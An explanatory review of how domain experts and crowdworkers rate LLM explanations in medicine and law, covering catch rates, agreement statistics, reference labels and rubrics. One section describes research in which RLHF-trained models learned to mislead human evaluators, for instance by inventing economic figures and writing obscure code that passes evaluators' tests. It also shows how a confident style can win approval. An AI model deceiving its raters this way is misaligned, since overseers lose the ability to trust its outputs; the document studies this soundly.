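# Expert Panels and Crowdworkers as Raters of Medical, Legal and Technical Explanations

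## What is rated, who rates it, and how raters are scored

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions about symptoms, contracts and engineering. They usually add a justification, which is the reasons, evidence or explanation they give for the answer. Companies that build these models and researchers who study them ask people to rate the justifications. Some raters are domain experts, such as physicians, lawyers and scientists, who have training or professional practice in the field. Generalist raters have no training in the field and may be employees, volunteers, or people who do short paid tasks online.

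### Right answers with false reasons

One exam question shows why an explanation needs its own rating. A 22-year-old woman becomes short of breath on a hike, and test-takers must choose the lung measurement that fits her underlying condition. She has asthma, and the correct option is a normal DLCO, a measure of how well gas passes from the lungs into the blood. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024) gave PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, the correct option and had it write the explanation. The explanation correctly identified asthma and a normal DLCO, but it also included the claim that asthma raises the FEV1/FVC ratio, the share of a full forced breath that leaves the lungs in the first second. Asthma typically lowers that ratio. The rater, who held an advanced degree in medicine or healthcare, wrote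 a correction but still scored the explanation 4 out of 5 for correctness.

PaLM 2 is long out of date, but newer models have the same problem. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested four models from 2025 on the Spanish examination for specialist medical training and had each model give a one-sentence reason for accepting or rejecting every option. Between 13% and 38% of the correct answers, depending on the model, rejected at least one wrong option for a clinically unsound reason. The models' confidence did not indicate which answers these were. Another language model graded each reason by comparing it with a physician's published commentary, so the percentages depend partly on that model's judgement. The four tested models were all small enough to run on one workstation, so the figures may not apply to the largest commercial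 systems.

*Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a wrong answer that followed partly correct medical reasoning and a correct answer that came from flawed reasoning.

Ratings depend heavily on how much text the rater judges at once. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had raters score whole chatbot responses to medical questions and then review the same responses section by section. Among responses with three or more sections and the highest possible accuracy score, most had an error in at least one section. An overall score can hide a false sentence, as the 4 out of 5 for the asthma explanation did.

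### What the ratings are for

The first use of ratings is to evaluate a model. Raters may score an explanation on a scale, apply a rubric (a written list of criteria), or pick the better of two explanations (a pairwise comparison). A comparison best isolates the quality of the justification when both answers are correct. In *MedGuideX* (2026), practising physicians compared the reasoning of two models on 30 cases that both had diagnosed correctly, without knowing which model had written which text.

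Physicians' time is expensive, so many studies add an LLM judge, a language model that rates language model output. *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of AI second opinions on medical cases, keeps physicians as the primary reference and recommends checking an LLM judge against them separately for each criterion, because the judge may agree with physicians on some criteria but not others.

The second use of ratings is training. A developer collects ratings, often pairwise comparisons, fits a separate model to predict them, and then adjusts the original model to earn higher predicted ratings, which serve as its reward. If raters approve a flawed explanation, the training pushes the model toward more explanations like it. However, according to *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), developers typically train reasoning models, which write out intermediate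 steps before answering, on whether the final answer is correct and do not explicitly supervise the reasoning. The asthma explanation would earn full reward under that scheme. Human ratings could correct this, but only if the rater notices the false reason and lowers the score enough to affect training.

### Expertise and hiring channel

A crowdworker is someone who takes short tasks through an online platform, whatever their expertise. Chen and colleagues used the term for raters they recruited through Prolific at $12 an hour, all of whom held a master's or doctoral degree in medicine or healthcare.

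Cecil and Freedman reversed the usual arrangement by using employees and collaborators, including AI researchers, as first-pass raters and recruiting experts through Prolific. These experts were physicians, whose professional certificates Prolific checks, and they reviewed disputed sections. Cecil and Freedman also used Prolific to recruit fact-checkers who had passed a skills test and needed no medical training.

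| | Crowd platform | Employee or collaborator |
|---|---|---|
| Domain expert | General practitioners | Medical professionals |
| Generalist rater | Fact-checkers | AI researchers |

Students in medical training also worked as first-pass raters, and they fit neither category well. Expertise also depends on the subject. The questions were about cystic fibrosis and infectious diseases in children, and a general practitioner has medical training but doesn't specialize in either. When a study reports what "crowdworkers" or "experts" found, readers have to look up who those raters were.

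### Catch rate, false alarm rate and flag rate

Three measures describe how a rater performs. The catch rate, which many papers call recall or sensitivity, is the share of flawed explanations that the rater marks as flawed. The false alarm rate is the share of sound explanations that the rater marks as flawed. The flag rate is the share of all explanations that the rater marks as flawed.

In this example with invented numbers, a generalist and an expert each read the same 1,000 explanations, of which 200 are flawed and 800 are sound. The generalist catches 20% of the flawed explanations and the expert catches 60%. Both wrongly reject 10% of the sound ones.

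The generalist's verdicts:

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as flawed | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Passed | 160 | 720 | 880 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The expert's verdicts:

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as flawed | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Passed | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Researchers can't tell a careful rater from a harsh one by flag rates alone. The generalist flags 12% of the explanations and the expert flags 20%. The expert's rate matches the true share of flawed explanations, but 80 of the expert's 200 flags fall on sound ones. Someone who flagged every fifth explanation without reading any would also have a 20% flag rate, and could expect to catch 40 flawed explanations and reject 160 sound ones.

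Precision is the share of a rater's flags that are correct. It is 33% for the generalist (40 of 120) and 60% for the expert (120 of 200). Their false alarm rates are identical, with 80 false alarms each, so the generalist's precision is lower because it has fewer correct flags.

Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor guide when flaws are rare. Out of 1,000 verdicts, the generalist gets 760 right and the expert 840. A rater who passed everything would get 800 right, more than the generalist, without catching a single flaw. For someone who wants to use the explanations, the share of passed explanations that are flawed matters more. That share is 18% for the generalist (160 of 880), only slightly below the 20% before rating, and 10% for the expert (80 of 800).

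### Percent agreement and chance-corrected agreement

Often nobody knows for certain which explanations are flawed, so a study reports how much its raters agree with one another. Percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict, can look high for an uninteresting reason. In the following table, also invented, two raters judge 100 explanations.

| | Second rater flags | Second rater passes | Total |
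|---|---|---|---|
| First rater flags | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| First rater passes | 8 | 84 | 92 |
| Total | 9 | 91 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 85 of the 100 explanations, but 84 of those are ones that neither flagged. Of the 16 explanations that at least one rater flagged, both flagged only one.

Chance-corrected agreement takes this into account. Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic for two raters, starts from how often they would agree if each scattered the same number of flags at random:

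chance agreement = (0.08 × 0.09) + (0.92 × 0.91) = 0.844

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.844) / (1 − 0.844) ≈ 0.04

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, but it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. Both are about 0.04 here, even though the raters agreed on 85% of the explanations. If each rater had flagged about half the explanations, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.70, because two raters who each flag half would agree only half the time by chance.

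The effect appears in Cecil and Freedman's study, where pairs of first-pass raters agreed on 85% of sections with an alpha of about 0.15. Both raters saw an error in only 2% of comparisons. The effect can also occur when errors are the more common rating, as it did for the physicians who reviewed mostly suspected errors (81% agreement, alpha of 0.05).

Some agreement statistics define chance differently. Bennett's S treats every category as equally likely, however often the raters use each one, and gives 0.70 for the table above, where kappa gives 0.04. Chen and colleagues reported S values of 0.60 for correctness and 0.65 for relevance, which cannot be compared with a kappa or an alpha from another study. For finding flaws, kappa's low value for the table seems fairer, since the two raters found almost entirely different flaws.

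High agreement also doesn't show that raters have a high catch rate. Suppose two generalists and two experts review the 1,000 invented explanations, with the rates given above, and make mistakes independently. The generalists would agree with each other on about 79% of items, and the experts on about 76%. The generalists would agree more often because they pass so many explanations. Kappa would be higher for the experts, at about 0.25 compared with about 0.02 for the generalists.

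Two raters can agree that an explanation is flawed but disagree about what is wrong with it. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) describes a chatbot's advice on weightlifting in pregnancy that a clinician and an LLM judge both rated incomplete. The clinician wanted a warning against weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge's comments identified a missing list of symptoms that should make a woman stop exercising and seek care. A developer who revised the advice using only the judge's comments would not address the clinician's safety concern.

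### Reference labels and the advantage they give experts

Someone must decide which explanations are flawed before a catch rate can be calculated. The verdict a study treats as correct is called the reference label. This label was given in the invented case, but in real studies experts usually supply it, which favours experts when a study compares them with other raters.

Expert raters have learned from the same textbooks as the people who made the labels, and they tend to distinguish slips from errors in the same way. They may also overlook the same things. In the earlier invented case, suppose an expert panel wrote the reference labels, raised no false alarms, and overlooked exactly the 80 flaws that the expert rater overlooked. The labels would then include only 120 of the 200 real flaws. The expert caught all 120, so the expert's measured catch rate would rise from 60% to 100%. If the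 generalist's 40 catches were spread evenly over the 200 real flaws, 24 would be among the 120 in the labels, and the generalist's rate would stay at 20%. The other 16 would count as false alarms even though they were correct. Complete overlap is an extreme assumption, but partial overlap would shift the scores in the same direction by less.

Scores also depend on how strictly a study applies the expert's text. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test built on real patients' questions, gives full marks only if the response matches the physician's core explanation, recommended next steps, warnings and level of urgency, so a defensible plan that differs from the physician's loses points. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues allowed for such differences by adding a separate label for reasons that differ from the physician's but are clinically correct and sufficient.

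Reference labels can also be wrong. *ClinicalBench* (2026), a test of questions about hospital records, compared an automatic scorer with a physician on 240 items, and the two agreed on only 54%. Faulty reference answers caused 63% of the cases in which the scorer was too strict and 85% of those in which it was too lenient. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues had to set aside 15 of 123 examination questions with physician commentary because the physician's answer did not match the answer key.

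Cecil and Freedman measured how much a score can depend on the choice of labels. When they used as reference only the sections on which all first-pass raters agreed, just six sections counted as errors, and 2% of an LLM judge's flags were right. After physicians reviewed the disputed sections, 90% of the same judge's flags were right. Some of that gain may be circular, because the judge's flags helped decide which sections went to review and the physicians could read its comments. The human first-pass raters' scores also varied, with 87% of their flags right by the physicians' labels and 75% by those of the fact-checkers, who had to look for published evidence.

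## Three views of who should rate specialized explanations

Researchers and developers disagree about who should rate medical, legal and technical explanations. Some want a domain expert to rate every one. Others think generalists can rate them well enough if there are many raters and they have sources to check. Still others want experts to write down what a good explanation must contain and leave the rating to generalists or language models.

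Developers seldom say which view they take. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) surveys research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to earn high ratings from people. Most of the papers it covers neither state nor defend the role they give raters, although that role determines whom a developer should hire.

### Only experts should rate

In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields, including biology, economics and law, because they did not trust generalists to judge whether a specialized answer was correct. They also doubted the usual remedy of giving generalists source documents, because a generalist may not understand a source well enough to tell whether it is valid or relevant.

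In one of their examples, an answer about blood clots wrongly claimed that blood thinners break clots down, and the expert cited this mistake as a reason for preferring the other answer. The claim sounds right to someone who knows the drugs only by name.

Xu and colleagues also compared 50 written justifications from their experts with 50 from crowdworkers who had rated answers for WebGPT, an OpenAI system from 2021. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. The two groups had rated answers to different questions, which may explain some of the gap. Wu and Aji (2023) likewise advise caution with crowd raters in *Style Over Substance*, though their study used questions that need no special training.

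In the invented case of 1,000 explanations, the generalist and the expert each approved 720 sound explanations, but the generalist also approved 160 flawed ones and the expert 80. Flawed explanations therefore made up 18% of those the generalist approved and 10% of those the expert approved. A developer who trained a model to imitate the approved explanations would give it twice as many bad examples by relying on the generalist.

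In RLHF, rating errors do harm through their effect on the reward. Suppose the model gets one point for each approval. The generalist approves 90% of sound explanations and 80% of flawed ones, so a sound explanation gets 0.1 points more on average than a flawed one. The expert approves 90% of sound explanations and 40% of flawed ones, a difference of 0.5 points. The model therefore gains five times as much from being accurate when the expert rates.

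A model may earn more reward by changing its style than by becoming more accurate. For example, a confident style could halve the number of explanations a rater flags, whether they are sound or flawed.

| What the model writes | Generalist approves | Expert approves |
|---|---|---|
| 200 flawed explanations in 1,000 | 88% | 80% |
| No flawed explanations | 90% | 90% |
| 200 flawed explanations, in the confident style | 94% | 90% |

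With the generalist as rater, removing every flaw gains the model 2 percentage points, while the confident style gains it 6 points and leaves all 200 flaws in place, so training would push the model toward the style. Even in the expert's column, the style gains the model exactly as much as accuracy does. The case for experts therefore depends on their resisting persuasion better than generalists do, as well as knowing more.

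### Experiments on training with human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with small models that are now well out of date. One model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Another wrote computer programs.

Wen and colleagues trained the models to satisfy automatic substitutes for human raters because collecting human ratings throughout training would have cost too much. For the reading questions, they trained one substitute on people's ratings of similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. For programming, the model earned the reward if its program passed the two simplest tests available. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests before deciding whether a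 program worked.

People then judged the models' output on 250 questions per task, without knowing whether it came from before or after the training. The reading evaluators were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, who had three minutes per question. The programming evaluators were 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes and could run the code.

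Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The evaluators also approved more of the wrong answers.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

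In the first row, the evaluators' catch rate fell from 59% to 35%, though they put in no less effort. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on each program after the training and wrote slightly more tests.

The trained reading model had become better at inventing evidence. In one case it used made-up economic figures to support a wrong answer about open-access journals, and the evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but still passed the evaluators' own tests.

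Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the answer was correct. Accuracy improved, and people's approval of wrong answers rose much less. But the reading model's explanations were generally unconvincing, because the training had not rewarded good explanations.

The experiment did not compare experts with generalists, which Wen and colleagues list as a limitation. The programming evaluators had training in their field, but they still approved many more faulty programs after the model's training. Their knowledge protected them only partly, at least when they were limited to ten minutes.

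Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute the result. They examined the code and found that the training software had cut the reading passages short. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified 86% to 88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The substitute raters were never given the passage. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and its raters had no basis for judging whether its answers were correct.

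Chandna and colleagues then repaired the version that used Chatbot Arena votes. They gave the full passage to both the model and its substitute rater, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original setup had produced no gain. When they put the old faults back into the new setup, the model learned almost nothing, so access to the passage explains much of the improvement. They did not repeat the human evaluations or repair the other two versions.

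In a longer version on the forum LessWrong, Chandna and colleagues write that the software also cut some programming problems short, but that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. In a reply included in the same post, Wen and colleagues argue that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. They say they withheld the passage to imitate a rater who has no time to check a long source.

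If one accepts that reply, the reading experiment is about raters who cannot check what they read. A generalist who rates a medical explanation without sources is in a similar position, so the experiment still supports the worry about generalists, but it is weak evidence that training on human approval generally makes models misleading. Chandna and colleagues accept that models have an incentive to mislead their raters, and question only how strongly standard training brings it out.

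*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, an increase of 48% over the version without RLHF. On the Marketplace test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and literally true statements that mislead. The study measured misleading language in general, so it does not show how often RLHF causes clinical or legal errors.

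The most direct test of whether expert ratings produce more accurate models would be to train one copy of a model on experts' ratings and another on generalists' ratings of the same explanations, then count each copy's errors. No published study seems to have done this, although suitable data exist. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of answers, each rated by two people with graduate degrees in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers. *ResponseRank* trained on one of the four ratings for each pair, chosen at random, which mixed the groups. *RE-PO* (2025) trained models on the same dataset and weighted each of the 227 raters by estimated reliability, regardless of expertise. Until someone compares the two groups separately, the claim that expert ratings produce more accurate models rests on reasoning like the arithmetic above.

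### Organized generalists are enough

Generalists are far easier to find than physicians or lawyers, so a developer can collect many more ratings from them. Anthropic researchers relied on this in 2022. In a passage that Coyne quotes, they hoped that varied data and "the 'wisdom of the crowd'" would be about as worthwhile an investment as a smaller dataset that they had checked more thoroughly. They let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and did not remove people for disagreeing. An ordinary person's opinion carries much more weight on those questions than on whether asthma raises or lowers the FEV1/FVC ratio.

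The statistical argument for using many raters applies to facts as well. Suppose the generalist and the expert from the invented case each compare a sound explanation with a flawed one, and choose at random when they would flag both or neither. The generalist picks the sound explanation 55% of the time and the expert 75%. A majority vote of about 45 such generalists would be right as often as the expert if they made their mistakes independently, but that condition is hard to meet when they all lack the same piece of knowledge.

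Developers can also learn whose ratings to trust. According to *REALM* (2026), most training pipelines take a majority vote and discard the record of who gave which rating. *REALM* proposes estimating each rater's expertise during training instead, which doesn't require answers already known to be correct. This could help a developer who doesn't know which few raters in a large crowd are knowledgeable.

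If the missing knowledge is in a document, generalists can look it up. WebGPT's raters worked this way, with source documents beside the answers. The repaired experiment by Chandna and colleagues gives this argument some support. Their substitute rater had learned from the votes of ordinary website visitors, and once it could see the passage, it guided the model to 72% accuracy without any added expert ratings.

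However, the answers to those questions were in the story, where a good reader could find them. A clinical trial or a court ruling is harder to use because the reader has to know whether the patients in the trial resemble this patient, or whether a later ruling has changed the law. Xu and colleagues also point out that checking statements against a handful of documents covers only part of an answer. An explanation can leave out an important cause of an illness without contradicting any document.

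Some researchers use generalists for a more modest purpose. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), non-experts did a blind comparison of a model's answers from before and after training. By majority vote, they preferred the trained model in 50.7% of comparisons and the original in 8.7%. Four LLM judges also favoured the trained model. Because the raters were non-experts and the test was small, the researchers treat the result as a check on the direction of change rather than a definitive evaluation. This seems a reasonable use of generalists, since the researchers wanted to know whether people liked the new answers better and did not need them to find errors.

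Laypeople have a better claim than experts to judge whether an explanation is clear. Patients and clients need to understand the explanations they receive, and a physician or lawyer can only guess what they will find clear. Xu and colleagues found that ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor for both experts and crowdworkers, so experts do care about clarity. But they already know the terms and can fill in a missing step without noticing the gap.

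Coyne's account explains why the two questions need different raters. On questions of fact, a rating counts as evidence, and its value depends on what the rater knows. On questions about what a community believes or prefers, raters should be representative of that community but need no special qualification. Coyne also describes a third possibility, in which representative members of the public have some authority to decide how a system behaves, much as a jury's verdict binds people who disagree with it.

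This affects how a developer should treat disagreement. If half of a group of patients can't follow an explanation of a kidney test, the developer has learned something about the explanation that averaging the ratings or removing the dissenters would hide. Removing lay raters who disagree with physicians about clarity would be worse, because it would leave only the patients who read explanations the way physicians do.

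Laypeople's approval is still weak evidence of accuracy. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, found that laypeople rated low-accuracy AI answers about as valid as doctors' answers. Coyne recommends that developers split a rating into separate dimensions and choose suitable raters for each. Laypeople would then judge whether an explanation is clear, and experts could still judge whether it is true. If developers ask only which explanation is better, they can't separate the two judgments afterwards.

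### Experts write the standard and others apply it

Suppose a physician writes a standard for the asthma question from the previous section that includes this criterion: "The explanation must not claim that asthma raises the FEV1/FVC ratio." A generalist who has never heard of the ratio can find the error by comparing the explanation with the criterion. The physician has to supply the knowledge only once for any careful reader to use it.

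OpenAI used a similar approach in 2022 for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. The company's researchers wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They also tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Coyne calls such raters an extension of the designers, because their job is to judge as the designers would if they had the time. If physicians or lawyers took the researchers' place, the raters' job would be to judge as those experts would.

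With clear criteria, raters also know what to judge. Coyne criticizes instructing raters only to make sure an answer is "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Raters may then follow company policy, their own opinion or what they think the public would say, which Coyne suggests is part of why they disagree so often. A list of required facts and warnings removes much of that uncertainty.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes BigLaw Bench, a set of 100 legal tasks from Harvey, a legal AI company. Legal experts wrote a rubric for each task, and other legal experts reviewed it. The rubrics award points for structure, style and substance, and deduct points for invented material, irrelevance and other faults. Yang and colleagues write that this method gives each score a documented basis, leaves raters less room for personal taste, and lets developers use the same criteria on many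 models.

The savings come from reusing rubrics. If the 1,000 explanations in the invented case were ten answers to each of 100 questions, experts would write 100 rubrics instead of reading 1,000 explanations. They could use the same rubrics for the next model. Rubrics can also provide the reward in training. Yang and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on rubric scores followed instructions better than models trained on preferences. In medicine and science, other models trained on rubric scores did better than models rewarded with an overall score on a scale.

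The weakness is that an expert has to anticipate the errors. With the criterion above, the generalist would catch a false claim about the FEV1/FVC ratio but might miss one about an asthma drug. Suppose the rubrics cover 80 of the 200 flaws in the invented case, and the generalist finds only those 80 and still wrongly rejects 80 sound explanations. The generalist then approves 840 explanations, of which 120 (14%) are flawed, compared with 18% for the unaided generalist and 10% for the expert. The rubrics would have to cover 120 flaws for the generalist to match the expert.

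Some qualities are difficult to put into criteria. An experienced lawyer may see that an argument is unlikely to persuade a particular court without being able to list its weaknesses. Yang and colleagues had practising attorneys judge the same legal work with and without a rubric. The attorneys' choices between two documents matched the intended quality ranking better than their rubric scores did.

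Whoever applies a criterion must interpret it. A generalist applying "Warns about serious side effects" must decide which side effects are serious, which takes medical knowledge. A language model applying the same criterion will rely on what it learned about those words in training. Coyne argues that in Constitutional AI, a method in which people choose written principles and a model judges answers by them, the model partly determines what the principles mean.

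Some developers would reduce the experts' role further by having a language model write the rubrics from reference answers. Yang and colleagues note a common assumption that such rubrics are roughly as informative as those written by experts. They consider this an open question in professional fields where experts dispute the reference answers themselves. If the assumption is wrong, a developer could consistently apply a faulty standard.

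### Where the views part

The choice of rater depends largely on how many more errors experts catch than generalists. If the generalist in the invented case caught 50% of flaws instead of 20%, flawed explanations would make up 12% of those approved, close to the expert's 10%, and few developers would pay much to close the gap. Experts' advantage may be smaller for a wrong drug dose, which a generalist can look up, than for a wrong clinical inference.

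The case for generalists also depends on more raters or better sources being able to catch the errors a generalist misses. A second generalist will often catch an error the first missed through carelessness. If both lack the knowledge to spot an error, the second will probably miss it too, and a source helps only if the raters understand it.

Expert-only rating and expert-written rubrics both assume that experts share a standard. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), on safety testing in mental health, cites a review which found that most major RLHF papers give no figures for agreement between raters. Xu and colleagues observed that their own experts often disagreed, and did not regard this as a failure by either expert. Two experts could accept the same facts and still differ on how much a missing detail should count. If that is the usual reason for disagreement, ratings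 from a single physician reflect that physician's priorities as well as medical knowledge.

Even experts who agree may be unable to write down their whole standard. The case for rubrics depends on the criteria covering most of the errors that matter, in words that someone without expert training can apply. Supporters of expert-only rating expect the most serious errors to be ones that nobody thought to list.

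The remaining disagreement is about cost. In the invented case, the expert finds three times as many flaws as the generalist, with the same number of false alarms, so an expert who charges three times as much per explanation costs the same per flaw found. If the expert charges more than that, the generalist is cheaper per flaw, but a developer who chooses the generalist approves 80 more flawed explanations in every 1,000.

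## Which errors doctors and laypeople catch in medical explanations

The invented case assumed catch rates of 20% for the generalist and 60% for the expert. Few measured rates exist in medicine, because most researchers have recorded what raters thought of a chatbot's answers without establishing which answers were flawed. The chatbots in these studies are also out of date. That matters less here because the subject is the raters, but newer models probably make fewer crude mistakes, so their remaining errors may be harder to catch than those described below.

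### Laypeople and inaccurate answers

Shekar and colleagues recruited 300 people online for three experiments on medical answers. They took 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where registered physicians reply, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer each one. Four practising physicians judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". An answer counted as high-accuracy if no physician chose "no" and at most two chose "maybe". 56% of the answers met that standard, and the other 44% were classed as low-accuracy.

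In the second experiment, 96 participants each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them. The answers came from a pool of 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy AI answers and 30 doctors' answers.

| | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness, out of 5 | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
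| Completeness, out of 5 | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Willingness to follow the advice, out of 5 | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

If "not valid" counts as a flag, the lay participants flagged 13% of the low-accuracy answers and 5% of the accurate ones. Ratings like these would hardly filter the answers, because 44% of the full set of GPT-3 answers were low-accuracy, and about 42% of those that laypeople passed would still be low-accuracy.

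For example, one patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The HealthTap doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube. GPT-3 wrote that the operation might help but was not guaranteed to. Its answer is clear and suitably cautious, so a reader who doesn't know where the air comes from has no reason to object to it.

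The doctors' low scores may reflect their writing more than the medical content of their answers. Participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand than the AI answers, and one doctor's reply about taping fingers contains several typing errors.

In another experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time and equally confident whether right or wrong. In the third experiment, participants saw answers labeled as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor with AI help. The doctor label raised trust in high-accuracy AI answers but not in low-accuracy ones, which weakly suggests that participants noticed some difference between them.

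The 13% catch rate depends on a debatable reference label. An answer with three "maybe" votes and one "yes" went into the low-accuracy group, although no physician had called it wrong. The physicians also seem to have known that a model had written the answers. When three of them later rated the doctors' answers, they scored the AI answers as significantly less accurate. Physicians who did not know the sources found no significant difference. Laypeople may therefore have been right to accept some of the low-accuracy answers.

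### Cancer patients and a chatbot's advice

People who live with an illness can be much harder to please than ordinary laypeople. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 4,257 message exchanges between cancer patients and 17 oncologists in China. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, answer the same messages. Two oncologists judged the accuracy of both sets of replies, and a third helped settle disagreements. A separate panel of 20 cancer patients in treatment rated how much they trusted the replies, with two patients rating each exchange.

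Some messages asked for an explanation of a symptom or test result, which Bai and colleagues call patient education. The others asked for help with a medical decision, such as choosing a treatment.

| | Chatbot, education | Physicians, education | Chatbot, decisions | Physicians, decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncologists found an inaccuracy | 7.6% | 4.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| Patients found the reply at least moderately trustworthy | 77.6% | 77.5% | 50.7% | 93.3% |

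The patients did not trust AI answers as Shekar and colleagues' participants did, at least on decisions. But their distrust did not match the chatbot's errors. The oncologists found more mistakes in its explanations than in its advice on decisions, yet the patients trusted its explanations as much as those from physicians. Although Bai and colleagues report that the chatbot was significantly less accurate than physicians only on decisions, an ordinary chi-square test on the counts in their table gives stronger evidence of a gap in explanations than in decisions.

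The patients' distrust would be a poor way to detect errors. They rated 933 of the chatbot's 1,893 replies about decisions below "moderately trustworthy", while the oncologists found errors in only 59. Even if the patients distrusted all 59, they also distrusted 874 replies that the oncologists considered accurate, so their false alarm rate was at least about 48%.

The patients may have noticed when a reply failed to take the sender's illness into account, which the oncologists' accuracy scale did not measure. Many of the messages came from people the physician already treated, who often leave out their medical history. The physician remembered that history, but the chatbot had only the message. In one exchange, a patient with a history of breast cancer complained of persistent back pain. The chatbot attributed the pain to muscles and joints, while a physician would have considered whether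 the cancer had spread.

However, a general dislike of the chatbot's replies would produce similar scores. On decisions, the patients also rated the chatbot as less complete and much less empathetic than the physicians, while the oncologists rated it as about equally complete and more empathetic. Bai and colleagues do not report whether the patients distrusted replies with errors more than replies without them, which would help distinguish between the two explanations.

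### Clinicians and laypeople on the same answers in Nigeria

Laypeople's preferences can also agree with clinicians' ratings. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, 2026), 36 doctors, nurses and community health workers in Lagos answered 15 questions from women about pregnancy, newborns, family planning and sexually transmitted infections. Each worker answered every question first without a chatbot and then with ChatGPT-3.5, for a total of 1,080 answers. Three physicians and a nurse scored the answers for qualities such as accuracy, safety and completeness. Eight women without clinical training compared 128 pairs of answers.

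The clinicians gave the chatbot-aided answers significantly higher scores on every measure. The women trusted the aided answer more in 60% of comparisons and found it more caring and easier to understand in 58%, although the result for caring was not statistically significant. Both panels saw the clearest improvement in answers by community health workers, who have the least formal training. The women trusted the aided versions of those answers more in 70% of comparisons.

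The agreement between the panels is encouraging for using lay ratings, but it is little evidence of how well either panel catches errors. Munnee and colleagues didn't ask the women whether the answers were accurate and had no reference label, so the share of errors each panel caught can't be calculated. Both panels may also have responded to length, since the aided answers averaged about 120 words and the others about 75. The women tended to find the aided answers easier to understand, even though those answers scored as harder to read on a standard readability formula.

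### Levels of medical training

If expertise makes the difference, raters with more medical training should catch more errors. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) at first appears to test this directly. The study used 70 questions that health professionals, nearly all physicians, had sent to the drug information centre at Hannover Medical School. ChatGPT 3.5 answered the same questions in German.

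Three evaluators then looked for false statements in both sets of answers. The "beginner" was a resident in internal medicine and toxicology with one year of experience, and the "advanced" evaluator was a resident in internal medicine with four years. The "expert" had worked for 23 years and specialized in clinical pharmacology.

| Evaluator | Chatbot answers flagged | Physicians' answers flagged |
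|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 32 of 70 (46%) | 4 of 70 (6%) |
| Advanced | 23 of 70 (33%) | 5 of 70 (7%) |
| Expert | 39 of 70 (56%) | 12 of 70 (17%) |

Krichevsky and colleagues write that error detection reflected the evaluators' expertise. The expert flagged the most chatbot answers, but the beginner flagged more than the advanced evaluator, so the number flagged did not rise steadily with expertise.

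More importantly, these rates measure how often each evaluator flagged an answer, and nobody established independently which answers contained errors. Suppose 40 of the 70 chatbot answers did. The expert, who flagged 39 answers, would have caught 39 of those 40 (98%) if every flag was correct, but only nine (23%) if the flags included all 30 sound answers. The beginner's catch rate could be anywhere from 5% to 80%. Both extremes are unlikely, but either evaluator could have caught more of the errors.

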